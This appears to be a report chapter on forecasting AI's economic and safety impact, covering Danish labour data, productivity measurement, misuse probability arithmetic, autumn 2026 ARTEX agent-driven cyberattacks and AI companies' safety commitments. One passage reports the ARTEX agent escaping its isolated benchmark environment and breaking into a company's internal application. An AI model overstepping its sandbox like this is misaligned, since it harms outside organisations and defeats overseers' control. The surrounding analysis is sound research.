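Denmark has unusually good evidence on workers because its statistical office can link survey answers to official pay records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. They compared how the earnings and hours of users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT launched. The average difference was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and people who reported large gains.

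About 85% of users said they had moved some of the saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks. Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Chatbots also created new work for 10% of teachers who had never used one, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use.

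Earnings are an imperfect measure of output. An accountant who handles 10% more clients at the same salary and in the same hours looks unchanged in these records. The time savings were also small. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated an average saving of 3%, so pay would have risen by only about 3% even if employers had passed on all of it. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

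*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a more recent working paper from Denmark's central bank, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. Employment at these firms, measured against each firm's own earlier trend, had fallen 6% behind non-adopters after two years and 11% by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than laying people off. The paper found no effect on wages.

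Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but their data ended a year earlier, and effects on hiring take time to build up. The small firms' productivity rose if they produced as much as before with fewer people, but not if they hired less because business was weaker. Employment records alone don't show which happened. Bonin and colleagues add that these firms employ too few people to noticeably affect the national total.

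*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, with about half of the gain coming from higher output (up 0.8%) and half from lower employment (down 0.7%). Most of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

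### The productivity J-curve

A 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on the "productivity J-curve" explains why a powerful technology might at first do little for measured productivity. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, a firm has to make complementary investments, such as training staff, reorganising work and cleaning up its data. National statistics count software and research as investment, but they miss most spending on training and reorganisation. The hours spent on this work are therefore counted immediately with no matching output, and the benefit comes later.

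If a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a year moves ten of them to redesigning the business around AI, the other 90 make 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. Once the new process is running, the 100 workers make 120 units, so measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per worker. If statisticians counted the redesign as output worth ten units, productivity would not fall at first and would later rise by 20%. Leaving the redesign out of output therefore understates productivity early on and overstates its later growth.

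Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the idea to computers, using firms' stock-market values to estimate the hidden investment. With that investment included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

Factory electrification is the classic example of a technology whose productivity gains came late. The economist Paul David compared it with computers in 1990, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites him for the point that organisational change can delay productivity gains. The large gains from electricity required new buildings, and owners had little reason to tear down old plants that still made money. Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations.

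The J-curve is weak as a forecasting tool because any disappointing figure fits its early part, and a technology that will never pay off looks the same for years. Researchers can already check one of its claims, that firms in the dip should be investing heavily in reorganisation, and the evidence is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard found many workers integrating and overseeing AI, and they see the hallmarks of a J-curve there. But in a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that most firms' adoption was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions, with little increase in capital per worker. They also found a productivity paradox, which they attribute to delayed revenue. The Productivity Institute reports that only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, so many firms have not yet entered the dip.

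### National productivity

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the late 1940s. It shows no obvious AI boom but does not rule out a moderate contribution from AI.

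AI's expected effect is small compared with everything else that affects growth. The executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years is just under 0.5 percentage points a year. If growth is 2.1%, AI might have added nothing, or it might have added 0.5 points to an underlying rate of 1.6%. No one can observe the US economy without AI to tell which is true. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, predicts that AI will add less than 0.07 points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. An effect that small can't be detected in a single year's figure.

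The AI boom also raises output through investment, separately from any gains from using AI. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), helped by business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product even if its computers never save anyone time. A forecaster who attributed that growth to AI's usefulness would be counting spending on the technology as a benefit of using it.

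Some real gains don't appear in economic statistics. Gross domestic product leaves out most of the value people get from a free chatbot, such as help with a tax form or homework. Price indices often miss improvements in quality, so a consultant who charges the same for a much better report appears no more productive. Statisticians in many countries measure parts of the public sector largely by what it costs, so they can miss improvements in a school's effectiveness. Comparisons between adopters and non-adopters miss any benefit that both groups receive, such as cheaper software.

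Records also miss some of the work that AI creates. If a teacher spends an extra hour working out whether a pupil wrote an essay, that hour will not appear in the chatbot company's records and will hardly show in the school's.

Better evidence will probably come first from firms' accounts. Humlum and Vestergaard studied pay and hours because they had company financial data only up to 2022. Researchers could link the pair's adoption surveys to later sales figures to see whether firms that encouraged AI went on to produce more per worker, which can't be seen in the national average.

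## Safety-relevant impact: few users, short delays

The Danish pay records and the American productivity figures both average over large numbers of people, most of whom used AI a little or not at all. Averages are useful for measuring economic benefits, because a firm's output grows only if many of its staff work better, but they are a poor guide to misuse, which may need only a few people. If 200 criminals in a country of 60 million used an AI agent to break into hospital computers, the hospitals would lose their records at an adoption rate of about 0.0003%.

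Criminals also skip most of the steps that slow a company down. They have no procurement rules or legal department, and they don't need a manager's attention, which American city staff ranked above everything else. They can also tolerate more failure. An insurer would drop an agent that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, but a thief who paid €2 per attempt would spend €2,000 per success and still profit if the stolen data sold for more.

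### How small chances add up

Suppose 1,000 people each make one independent attempt at a crime, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of attempts | At least one success, p = 0.1% | At least one success, p = 0.05% |
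|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

The last column halves p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, as a forecaster might halve a trial result to allow for the scale-up penalty. With ten attempts, this also halves the chance of at least one success. With 10,000, at least one success is nearly certain either way, although the expected number falls from ten to five. A discount that suits estimates of average benefit can therefore make almost no difference to the chance of at least one disaster.

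The same table can show how much risk AI adds. If 0.05% of attempts succeed without AI and 0.1% succeed with it, AI raises the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts from 39% to 63%. Attributing the full 63% to AI would ignore the 39% chance that exists without it.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one outcome does not change the odds for the others. Real attempts often succeed or fail for a shared reason, such as a mistake in the instructions a model gives to everyone who asks. Shared causes make harm less likely but larger when it happens. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of never working and a 10% chance of working 1% of the time. An average attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, and 1,000 attempts still produce one success on average. But the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to 10%, and when the method does work, it produces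 about ten successes.

Later attempts are also more likely to succeed when criminals copy what worked, and less likely when defenders fix the weakness after the first attack. The number of attempts is uncertain as well, because it depends on how many people want to carry out an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to fundamentally change their goals, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

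### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks fit this arithmetic unusually well because software can repeat an attempt thousands of times. The tool that attracted the most attention in autumn 2026 was ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

The penetration-testing tool ARTEX appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). According to an FBI alert, malicious use began no later than August (gHale, 2026, *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*). Attackers therefore took about five weeks at most to start using the tool, whereas the S-curves that describe adoption by companies and households usually span years.

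In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance firm, and the program's author then stopped publishing the code. Other people had already made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, so withdrawing the tool did little good. Unlike a therapy, which often disappears when its grant ends, a program can survive without a sponsor.

Many people download a tool like ARTEX out of curiosity or to test their own systems, so the number of copies is not a count of attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found over 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed on the internet in early November, but that figure does not show how many belonged to criminals. The number of users may matter less than what each one can do. CrowdStrike found that a single group with links to China had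 used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at important decisions.

The attempts are also fast and cheap. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber security agency. The FBI found that some real attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that attackers used to need both skill and intent but now need only intent. That is probably an overstatement, since a person was steering the largest campaign CrowdStrike described.

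A security researcher was testing the agent ARTEX on a hacking benchmark when it escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a software company. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had obtained. For economic uses, benchmark scores usually overstate what a system will do at work, but here the agent carried out a real attack during a test that was supposed to simulate one.

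On 24 November the UK's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, and they exploited no new kind of weakness.

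Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks that matched the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the autumn attacks mostly used old weaknesses. But the NCSC dated the rise to September and did not announce it until late November, so a forecaster who waits for official confirmation may be more than two months behind.

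Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly fivefold, from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

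On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. The FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October.

### Speed and severity

These sources agree that criminals adopted a new tool quickly. It went from release to widespread criminal use in about three months, and reports of breaches in at least one country rose steeply at the same time. The sources hardly measure how severe the harm was.

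The FBI notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks but names no victims, as Constantin (2026) points out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The NCSC's chief executive did give a measure of severity before the autumn, saying in 2026 that the UK was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate roughly unchanged since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). An updated count would help a forecaster more than another description of the rise, but Martin's report on the November warning doesn't include one.

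Of the 830 October reports in the Japanese data, 588 concerned fewer than 100,000 people each, and four concerned more than 10 million. Since April the leaks have exposed 260 million personal records, about twice Japan's population, because many people's data leaked more than once. The figures exclude finance and telecoms companies. A leaked email address and a leaked medical history each count as one record, and the totals do not show how many people lost money.

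The number of reports is also an unreliable count of attacks. On 13 November, one attack on KARTE, a Japanese service that other firms use to handle customer information, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Breaches at such providers rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. Counting affected companies would turn one successful attack into thousands of incidents. The independence assumption fails here in a way that makes harm larger.

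Nobody has measured how much of the Japanese surge AI caused. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the breaches to AI tools without giving a share, and there is no country without AI-assisted attacks to compare Japan with. Publicity may also have led companies to look for breaches they would otherwise have missed. The fivefold jump came within weeks of a new tool's spread, so AI likely caused much of it, but forecasters should not attribute all of it to AI.

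### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology laboratory work is done by hand, and a failed attempt can take weeks, while a failed cyberattack takes minutes and costs a few euros. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The developers' safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled a demanding piece of virology. They worked alone, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

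The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In these intention-to-treat figures, the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures.

The secondary results slightly favour the models. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and they got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data, and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

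The gains were much larger on a computer. Zhang's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, much like the chatbots that identified illnesses more accurately alone than when ordinary people used them. The 4.16 figure is for accuracy on written problems and the 1.4 figure is for completion of laboratory work, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to the lab. But the larger effect on written problems is what implementation research would predict.

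Between weeks two and eight, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial is reassuring about typical beginners in mid-2025 but provides much less evidence about rare successes. With 77 people per group, it could not detect a change in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A determined person might also have some training, a partner and more than eight weeks. The models tested are now over a year old, and their wrong answers were one thing that limited their usefulness.

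The risk from biological weapons also depends on the number of attempts. Very few people try to make one, so the chance of at least one success is close to the number of attempts multiplied by each attempt's chance of success. With ten attempts at 0.1% each, a 1.4-fold improvement raises the chance of at least one success, which would be very bad, from 1.0% to 1.4%. In cybercrime, where there are thousands of attempts, the same improvement would mostly mean more successes.

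### AI companies as their own first customers

Companies that build AI are probably its fastest legitimate adopters. Their engineers can use a new model before the public can, they know its weaknesses, and their managers already want it to succeed. Much of their work is code that a computer can check. Their speed matters for safety because faster AI research leaves less time to test each model and agree on rules for it.

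Anthropic's published figures for Claude's share of its work rise steeply. In mid-2026, a headline in The Next Web put Claude's share of the company's code at 80% (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), while one in The Decoder put it at over 90%, probably because they differed on what counts as Claude's code. By September the share was over 90% of code contributions, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

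The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is far faster than any workplace adoption described earlier. But Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, and the figure measures who led the work rather than how much it achieved. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it offers internal evidence instead.

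An internal Anthropic measure comes closer to research ability by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is progress in judgement, but the measure covers single decisions, and a project depends on a long series of them.

Code volume is the weakest guide to research speed. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) of METR put that number into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that code is as good and concise as it used to be, which is doubtful because maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR complained of long-winded code.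 He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic gives a lower estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), its August 2026 Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI but did not put it at twice as fast. This is compatible with eight times as much code. By Amdahl's law, making coding eight times as fast less than doubles the speed of the whole job if coding originally took up less than 57% of the time.

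In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The baseline differs from the one behind the eightfold figure, but such a large increase in the same quarter that Anthropic estimated its research speed-up at less than twofold suggests that code output no longer closely tracks research speed. METR's October assessment, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, does not settle how large the speed-up is either. Even a 1.5-fold speed-up would fit a year of research into eight months, so the disagreement is about how much the delay has shortened.

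### Safety measures as interventions

As with reading programmes, people have to adopt safety measures, use them properly and keep using them. The NCSC wrote that organisations could prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen by following existing good practice. The server in the Dutch test was out of date. In these cases the remedy already existed, but defenders were slower to install it than attackers were to adopt their tool.

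Defence also needs much higher adoption than most interventions do. Adoption of 99% would be an excellent result for a school programme, but if 99% of 100,000 organisations fix a weakness, an agent that scans all of them will find the 1,000 that have not. The FBI now asks organisations to isolate compromised systems automatically and to replace permanent passwords for machines with short-lived ones. Both are new routines, the type of change that American cities adopted least often.

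Defenders can use the same tools. After its breach, WorkOS began running ARTEX against its own systems. David Chismon of the NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

Another problem with rules for organisations that use AI is that a company can follow them only on paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had a language model play four roles at a lender, from system owner to senior executive, and apply the framework to difficult cases. A language model also scored the 120 responses.

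The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own role, but the tasks were less likely to matter when the role lacked the authority to act on the findings. The framework also fitted a conventional model that scores loan applications better than it fitted an AI assistant built into the lender's daily work. Simons and Broniatowski do not claim to predict how real employees behave, and simulated managers do not face deadlines or office politics. Their distinction between producing documents and reducing risk is still useful, because a survey of whether companies use a framework would count both as use.

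At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. By late 2025, METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. That is a higher rate than the 27% of city trials, though writing a policy is the easiest part. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

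### Whether commitments last

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a promise to pause work on more capable models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It kept other measures, including regular published reports on risk.

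Anthropic is still open to pausing frontier AI development, but holds that any pause must be collective. The Decoder reports that in mid-2026 the company argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, in a form that others could verify.

Critics think Anthropic abandoned a promise when keeping it became expensive. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so the signatories' reasons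 probably differed.

Chambers and colleagues' argument about adapting programmes applies here. Anthropic can fairly describe the new policy as an adaptation to competitors not making the same promise. But an adaptation should preserve whatever made the original work, and the point of a unilateral pause was that it did not depend on competitors. Anthropic may be right that such a pause would have achieved little, but if so, forecasts that counted on the original commitment overestimated the protection it offered.

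The pledge lasted about two years and five months, which is a poor test of its durability because a promise to pause requires nothing of a company until its conditions are met. A company that has never had to pause has shown very little commitment compared with a clinic that has paid to offer a therapy every week for three years. Forecasters should give most weight to safety measures that a company already pays for and those that outsiders can enforce. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes it harder to abandon a framework quietly, but companies still decide most of what it contains.

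## Turning the stages into a forecast

A company may drop a safety commitment, and employees may stop opening a tool their employer paid for. A forecaster can allow for both in the same way, by multiplying the full effect by the share of it that survives. Applying this to every stage between a test and its result in the world gives a formula:

impact = s × a × m × r × v

All five factors can change over time, so each forecast needs a date.

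| Factor | Meaning | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| s, success on real tasks | Share of real tasks on which the tool produces work people can use | Blind review by the people who would have to accept the work |
| a, adoption | Share of the relevant population that has started using the tool | Surveys of workers or firms, extended with an S-curve |
| m, implementation factor | Share of the use that follows the intended pattern | Usage logs, observers, trials that report take-up |
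| r, sustained use | Share of the use that continues at the forecast date | Surveys that follow the same users over time |
| v, value | What success on the tasks is worth in hours, money or lives | Timed trials, with an allowance for the rest of the job |

Health researchers have multiplied factors in this way for years. Their older formula for a programme's impact multiplied reach (the share of people it reached) by efficacy (how well it worked). The RE-AIM framework added adoption, implementation and maintenance to the product.

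*Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction* applied both formulas in Zambia to a garment that slows severe bleeding after childbirth by squeezing the lower body. During the study, 88% of participating facilities used the garment, and 97% of the uses were clinically appropriate, so the older formula gives 85%. In addition, 97% of providers supported introducing the garment, and staff averaged 79% on tests after training. Including those two figures lowers the product to 65%, before accounting for maintenance.

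It is hard to say what the 65% is a percentage of, because a test score is not a share of the patients and appropriate use is not the same as a life saved. Multiplying the factors gives a clear result only if each is a share of what the previous one left. *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling* points out that this is easy to get wrong with RE-AIM, which mixes measures of individuals with measures of organisations. Suppose 40% of firms buy an AI tool and half of the staff at those firms use it. Users are then 20% of all workers only if the buyers are of average size. If the buyers are large firms that employ 70% of the workforce, users are 35% of all workers.

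### A worked example

In this invented example, a model scores 80% on a programming benchmark, and half of the work that passes is usable, so s is 40%. Of the developers who could use the tool, 40% start. Half of their use is as intended, and 70% of the use continues a year later.

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.056

The tool therefore successfully completes 5.6% of these tasks across the whole population, about a fourteenth of the benchmark score. The value factor converts this into the share of working hours saved. If the tasks take up 10% of developers' working hours and each success saves half the time the task would have taken, the saving is 0.056 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.28% of their hours.

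Raising the benchmark score to 100% would increase the 5.6% only to 7%, while doubling adoption to 80% would increase it to 11.2%. Two years earlier, the same tool might have succeeded on 20% of real tasks with 10% of developers using it, which gives 0.7%. Success then doubled and adoption quadrupled, so impact rose eightfold. Extending either trend alone would have underestimated that growth.

The example assumes that the badly used half has no effect. It could do harm, as it did for the pupils who learned less with unrestricted GPT-4. If each bad use does a fifth as much harm as a good use does good, the implementation factor falls from 0.5 to 0.4 (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2) and the result to 4.5%. If the harm equals the good, the result is zero. The formula also does not suit crimes that need only a few people, where the number of attempts matters more than the average user.

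### How the errors compound

Suppose the estimate for each of the five factors could be 1.5 times too high or too low. That much doubt is realistic, since the two logistic curves fitted to the same Census Bureau data on firms gave 28% and 62% adoption for 2030, about a factor of 1.5 on either side of 42%.

If all five estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Independent errors tend to partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Multiplying the estimates adds their logarithms, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5, in either direction.

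In practice, the errors are probably correlated, because a forecaster who is too impressed by a product will tend to overrate its usefulness, adoption and staying power together. For n equally uncertain factors whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the exponent becomes √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the product | Range around 0.28% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times either way | 0.11% to 0.69% |
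| 0.3 | 3.8 times | 0.07% to 1.1% |
| 1 | 7.6 times | 0.04% to 2.1% |

The upper ends are a little too high, because raising 70% sustained use by half would put it above 100%. Even so, a modest correlation widens the range a good deal.

When one estimate is much less certain than the rest, it accounts for nearly all of the forecast's uncertainty, so research time is better spent on improving that estimate than the others. If adoption is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the other four estimates by a factor of 1.2 each, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3.2. Knowing the other four perfectly would reduce this only to 3.

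### From a gap to a delay

A loss of 94% sounds like a reason to ignore the technology, but if capability is growing fast, impact may catch up soon. Suppose the quantity of useful work that models could do doubles every D months, and a fixed share k of it turns into real impact. After L months the potential has grown by 2^(L/D). Impact then equals today's potential when

k × 2^(L/D) = 1, so L = D × log₂(1/k).

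Each halving between potential and impact delays impact by one doubling time, D. If k is 50%, the delay is D months, and if k is 25%, it is 2D months.

| Share that survives (k) | Delay if D is 4 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 23 months |
| 5.6% | 17 months | 29 months |
| 1% | 27 months | 47 months |

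An error in k changes the estimated time less than it changes the estimated impact. If 5.6% is too high or too low by a factor of 2.5, the 17 months become 11 or 22.

Values for D usually come from time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half of the time. METR (2026) reported in January that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. On a different set of machine-learning tasks, *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months (range 3.8 to 5.8). A doubling time of four months is therefore a fair reading of the early-2026 evidence.

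The measurements behind that reading are shaky for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the human times for the rest, while language models estimated the human times for WeirdML. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* adds that METR's test was nearly saturated by the time it measured Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, so the newest figures are the noisiest.

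### When the delay formula fails

The worked example breaks the formula's first assumption because a benchmark score of 80% cannot double. With the other factors fixed, even a perfect score would produce an impact of only 7%, so the impact could never reach 80%. The 17-month figure applies only to a quantity with no ceiling, such as the amount of work models could do, and only if the share of that quantity that survives is also 5.6%.

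Time horizons have no ceiling, but impact is probably not proportional to them. Doubling a model's time horizon from 10 to 20 hours does not double its value to an office whose tasks mostly take an hour. Where AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Impact can also grow faster than time horizons, when a small improvement makes a model capable enough for an employer to hand it a whole job.

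The share that survives will change too. If k starts at 5.6% and doubles every year as more people adopt the tool, the 17 months shrink to about 12. They stretch to 25 if k halves every year, which could happen if models improve faster than people find uses for them.

Much of the delay consists of budget rounds, training and legal review, which take the same number of months however fast the models improve. The delay may therefore stay the same when AI progress speeds up, whereas the formula with a constant k implies that it gets shorter, because D is smaller. If the delay is fixed at T months, then k = 2^(−T/D). A 17-month delay leaves 19% of current potential in use when capability doubles every seven months, and 5% when it doubles every four. The gap would then widen during fast progress even though organisations were no slower than before. Someone who measures k once cannot tell whether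 the share or the delay is stable, but measuring it again after the pace of progress has changed would help to settle this.

### Losses counted twice

A forecaster can easily count the same loss twice. A survey of current AI use already excludes people who gave up, so multiplying its result by a sustainment rate removes them again. An intention-to-treat effect already includes people who never used the tool in its average. If staff who were offered an AI tool saved an average of 20 minutes a day, and 40% of them used it, an employer who expects similar take-up should forecast 20 minutes. Multiplying by 40% again would wrongly give 8 minutes. Applying a general 50% scale-up discount after multiplying the stages together would also count some losses twice, because the 50% partly reflects poorer delivery.

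Multiplying averages can also make a forecast too low. Suppose half of all firms are well run, and 60% of their workers adopt an AI tool, with 80% of those adopters using it as intended. At the other half, both figures are 20%. The averages are 40% and 50%, which multiply to 20%, but the true share of workers using the tool as intended is the average of 48% and 4%, or 26%. Measuring the implementation factor among actual users, most of whom work at the well-run firms, gives 65%, and multiplying that by 40% adoption gives the correct 26%.

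The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), which advises the state's legislature on which programmes are worth their cost, has dealt with a related problem for years. It shrinks published effects when a study has features that tend to inflate them, such as a programme's developer taking part in the research. Its analysts run a regression across many studies, in which the constant, α, is the effect in studies without these features and each feature adds an amount β. WSIPP's older method calculated a separate multiplier for each feature, α / (α + β), and multiplied them together. Its newer method uses one multiplier, α / (α + the sum of the βs).

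If the true effect is 0.2 and two features each add 0.2, a study with both features reports 0.6. The older method multiplies this by 0.5 twice and gets 0.15, which is too low. The newer method multiplies by 0.2/0.6 and gets the correct 0.2.

The two methods can give very different results. For school programmes, WSIPP lists multipliers of 0.43 for developer involvement, 0.23 for a weak outcome measure and 0.22 for an artificial setting. A study with all three features would keep 2.2% of its effect under the older method, and 10.8% if the same figures were combined by the newer one. As of its December 2024 documentation, WSIPP had applied the newer method only to juvenile justice, where it found that none of the features needed a discount.

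The same thing may happen to a chain of AI discounts. If a forecaster uses one study to estimate the loss from messy tasks and another to estimate the loss from untrained users, and each study's estimate already includes some of both losses, the product will be too low.

### Borrowed discounts

WSIPP's discounts also vary by field, so a discount from one field may not apply in another. Its multiplier for developer involvement is 0.33 in substance abuse prevention, 0.79 in adult depression and anxiety, and 1 (no discount) in workforce development. Some multipliers of 1 may only reflect too few studies to detect a difference, since WSIPP adjusts only when its regression finds a statistically significant one.

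A discount also depends on what caused the loss, so one measured in another field may not apply to AI. Most of the gap in effect between nudges reported in journals and nudges run by governments came from publication selection, which has no close equivalent in a benchmark score on a fixed set of tasks. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. That is close to the median loss in scaled-up health programmes, but only by coincidence, because those programmes lost their effect through changes in staff, support and participants, none of which affects whether a patch works.

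Even within one field, the borrowed number may be wrong. *A narrative review of economic constructs* cites a review of obesity programmes as finding effects "typically 75% lower" after scale-up, while Lane, McCrabb and colleagues cite a median of 51.3% retained for such programmes. The 75% looks like another mix-up between the share lost and the share kept. A model that used it would wrongly cut its forecast roughly in half.

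### Discounts in health economics

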